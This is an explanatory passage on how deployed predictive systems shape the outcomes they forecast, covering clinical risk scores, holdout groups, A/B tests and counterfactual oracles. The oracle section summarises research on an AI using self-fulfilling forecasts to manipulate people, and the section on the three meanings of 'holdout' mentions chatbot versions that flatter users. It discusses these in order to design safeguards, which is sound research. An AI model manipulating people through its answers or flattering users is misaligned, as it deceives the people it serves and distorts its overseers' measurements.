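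Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that no other method works as well in general, because hospitals rarely know how far a score influenced each decision. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes an alternative for hospitals that know more. The method estimates how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and adds them back. If 15 of 100 flagged patients fall ill and the treatment prevented 25 illnesses, the risk without the score was 40%. In simulations, this recovered the true accuracy of models that had appeared to get worse only because doctors acted on them. But the method requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can bias that estimate. A randomised trial could provide a sound estimate, but it would again mean leaving some people untreated.

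### What hospitals can and cannot see

Accuracy can improve while patients do worse, so a hospital cannot rely on poor accuracy to reveal a harmful score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. The hospital treats only those who a model predicts will survive for six months. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, although these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

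Suppose that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, but without treatment only 20% of those with fast-growing tumours do. Under the new policy, the gap between the groups widens from 20 to 40 percentage points. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because the hospital stopped treating the patients who benefited most from treatment.

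Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a simple setting with two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also prove that, in this setting, a model whose probabilities stay accurate after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it can't have changed the outcomes. In the opening example, by contrast, the score's forecast of 40% looks wrong because doctors acted on it successfully.

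Direct measurements of such loops in deployed medical AI are scarce, and the closest evidence concerns prognosis by doctors. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who died after a cardiac arrest, whether from withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. The median estimate was below 1%, and the experts knew that the patients had died. Most of these patients would probably not have recovered, but in some cases a poor prognosis may have contributed to the death that then appeared to confirm it.

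Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) found more reassuring results in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year, but none of those with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days did. So the link between unfavourable results and poor outcomes doesn't seem to come mainly from early withdrawal of treatment. With only 33 good outcomes, however, there could have been no false alarms by chance even if the underlying rate was about 9%. The patients were also not a random holdout, because the study excluded those whose life support ended early, and the doctors of the remaining patients saw the test results.

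*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only if there are some outcomes the predictions didn't influence. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance, so it excludes them and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. If the hospital excludes every such patient, it has no uninfluenced outcomes to weight more heavily.

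A holdout can also show why a model has become less accurate. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found that the probabilities from four deployed clinical systems became less reliable over time. The decline was linked mainly to changes in hospital workflow, such as missing or late data, but the study could not isolate the systems' own influence. If a score also becomes less accurate for patients whose doctors don't see it, something other than its influence must have changed. The score's influence is the likelier cause when accuracy falls only for patients whose doctors do see it.

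### Three meanings of "holdout"

Developers use the word "holdout" for three arrangements, and only one of them is free of the system's influence. The risk-score example shows the difference:

| What the developers hold back | Outcome for the patients at 40% risk | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients' records, which they leave out of training | Doctors saw the score and treated them, so 15% fell ill | Whether the model fits records it has not seen |
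| The new model, from patients who keep the old one | Doctors saw the old score and treated them, so 15% fell ill | How the two versions differ |
| Any score at all | Doctors had no score to act on, so 40% fell ill | What happens without the system |

Leaving records out of training prevents a model from passing a test by memorising the answers, but those answers still reflect the effects of treatment. A retrained model that wrongly predicts 15% would score perfectly on the held-out records. Similarly, keeping some users on an older chatbot can show what an update changed, but not what both versions have in common. If both flatter their users, flattery will affect the ratings in both groups.

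Hospitals often have unexposed patients before they start using a model. In a *silent deployment*, the model makes predictions that no clinician sees. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a test on 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital. The model predicted how long each patient would stay, and the researchers compared its stored predictions with the actual stays. This is a fair test of the forecasts, but there are no new unexposed patients once clinicians start to see every prediction.

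### When two test groups share their data

An A/B test, such as those that favoured OpenAI's GPT-4o update, normally has no unexposed group because everyone gets one version or the other. The comparison between versions can also fail if both keep learning from the same pool of data.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They studied a recommender that was changed to promote recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the change, engagement with new content rose more in those whose viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it. The shared system had probably learned which new items were popular and started recommending them everywhere. This evidence is a correlation, so other links between the countries may have contributed.

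Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win a test. Suppose there are ten videos, and 60% of viewers like the best one while 40% like each of the others. One algorithm explores by showing a random video 10% of the time and the best one otherwise, which earns likes from 58% of viewers. The other always shows whichever video has done best so far. By itself, it settles on an ordinary video half the time and averages 50%. But in a test with shared data, it learns from the first algorithm's exploration, finds the best video and reaches 60%. The company would then deploy it to everyone, which would end the exploration that its result depended on.

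In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove that such reversals happen in standard models when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the better algorithm, since each algorithm's exploration lowers its own results. They suggest a check that companies can run during an ordinary rollout, in which the apparent winner gets a growing share of users. If average performance across all users falls as that share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

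Pooled data can also recreate the mistake from the game with the prize and the frog. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test of two algorithms, only one of which has access to a certain fact about users. When the other algorithm trains on the pooled records, its data include which recommendations succeeded but not the fact the first algorithm used to choose them. Training each algorithm only on its own records fixes this but leaves each with less data.

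Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of keeping test groups apart:

| Design | What it separates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Both learn from less data, which may harm one more than the other |
| Clustered users | People with similar tastes, such as those in one country, get the same algorithm | Estimates are less precise, and some influence crosses between clusters |
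| Split users and items | Each group of users sees only its own set of items | Both algorithms have less data and fewer items to recommend |

All three methods reduced the bias in the main simulation, where splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worked least well. However, clustering didn't introduce a new bias from smaller datasets. When the test groups differ in size, developers using separate data can compare two equal groups and leave everyone else out of the analysis.

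Clustering also helps when users influence one another directly. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) tested a feature for sharing content on a social platform. The effect on retention was hard to tell from noise when users were randomly assigned as individuals, but there was a clear gain when they were assigned by cluster. People without the feature had probably benefited from friends who had it, which hid the difference in the first test.

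These designs leave each algorithm's influence on its own users in place. Brennan and colleagues think this is right, because that influence is part of what a company needs to measure before deploying the algorithm to everyone. A company that wants to know what people would do without any recommendations needs a group that receives none.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Developers can build the same separation into a system's reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an *oracle* as an AI system that can act only by answering questions. A very capable oracle could still use its answers to manipulate people, for example by giving a self-fulfilling forecast. The paper describes a *counterfactual oracle* that gets no reward from such manipulation.

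After each answer, a random event decides who will see it. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the outcome, and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. *S* is a scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)², under which the best answer is the average outcome that the oracle expects. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

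Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. If it had been retrained on the public outcomes instead, its forecast for this company would have risen to 10.5, at which point the profit would also have been 10.5.

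*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain the benefit. No path leads from the answer people read, through its effects on the world, to the oracle's reward, so those effects cannot increase the reward. As with path-specific objectives, the answers can still influence people, but here the effects of that influence also stay out of the training data.

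The drawback is that the oracle learns nothing from most of its answers. If it hides one answer in a hundred, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The questions must also have outcomes that a machine can check without being open to manipulation. If the question is whether a treatment works, people must try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's reply.

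*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its output. In a stronger version, people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain result. This works only if the model treats the number as truly random, and its developers can't guarantee that it will. The paper also argues that the imagined world should contain no other powerful AI systems, since models that predict one another create further problems.

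In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked has read it. But if the oracle must instead give a forecast that stays true after publication, several forecasts may qualify. If investors react to a start-up's forecast, both a 10% and a 90% chance of success might come true once announced, and an oracle that picks one decides the company's future. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose. If the oracle were forecasting the company's profit, the answer would be a range from 6, the profit without a forecast, to 10.5, provided people react to a range much as they would to some figure within it.

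The better answer depends on the decision. A doctor considering treatment needs to know the patient's risk without treatment, so a forecast for the hidden case is the right one. An investor who acts after everyone has read the forecast needs to know what will happen then, and 6 would be too low.

### The cost of leaving people out

Withholding a useful system harms some of the people who go without it. In the opening example, holding out 1,000 patients leads to 250 extra illnesses. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to a small group, while the alternatives spread it across all future patients. They draw the holdout only from patients seen shortly before each update, so the hospital doesn't have to withhold the score all the time. They accept that in some settings it is wrong to leave even one person without a score, and that everyone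 then gets a less accurate one.

Ansari and colleagues are more doubtful. They compare the practice to a randomised trial that never ends, and argue that it becomes harder to justify once the system is part of standard care. The objection is weaker before anyone has shown that the system helps. In the radiotherapy example, the patients without a score would have been better off. Once a benefit is clear, whether a holdout is justified depends on how serious the outcome is and how quickly the model would otherwise go out of date.

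Slow outcomes make the problem worse. For a score that predicts heart disease over ten years, a new holdout takes ten years to produce full results, and by then the patients and treatments will have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues note that randomised trials of intensive-care models can also take so long that the model is outdated by the end.

### Influence that reaches the unexposed

The system can also affect people in a holdout indirectly. Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which kinds of patients the model scores as high-risk, and treat similar patients in the holdout. If they treat 20% of the holdout patients who have a 40% risk, only 35% of those patients will fall ill, and the retrained model will underestimate the risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors care for the two groups. Assigning whole hospitals to one group or the other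 would separate them further, but hospitals differ, so the comparison would need many of them.

Keeping people free of a chatbot's influence is harder. Someone who has never used the chatbot may still read articles it helped write or hear its claims from friends. If the chatbot raises belief in a claim by 10 points among its users and by 4 points among everyone else, comparing the two groups will show an effect of only 6 points. The measured effect shrinks as more of the influence reaches people who don't use the chatbot.

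Once most people use chatbots, the remaining non-users also become less typical. They may be older, poorer, more private or more sceptical, and any of these differences could explain why their beliefs differ. Random assignment avoids this problem, but a company can't randomly assign people to have had no past exposure, so it has to choose the holdout group before release. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise urge developers to decide before deploying a model how they will update it.

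Text from before generative AI is a holdout that already exists. Chatbots can't have influenced what people wrote before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, except for the few people who had access to earlier language models. Researchers can use this text to check how common a phrase or belief was before then. It still contains some machine output, since Google's training data already included some of its own translations by 2011. Researchers also need archived copies, because people may have edited a page since the date printed on it.

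Chatbots did not influence this text, but developers have trained models on much of it, so a model may do well on a test made from old text by remembering the answers. Old text also has no information about later events, and it becomes a worse guide to current language and opinion every year. If a phrase was twice as common in 2026 as in 2022, chatbots may have spread it, or people may have adopted it for other reasons. Old text can show how common the phrase was before chatbots, but not how its use would have changed without them.

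Developers can collect new text by paying people to write under supervision without AI tools. This keeps model-generated text out of the new data, but the writers may have spent years reading such text, which could influence how they write.
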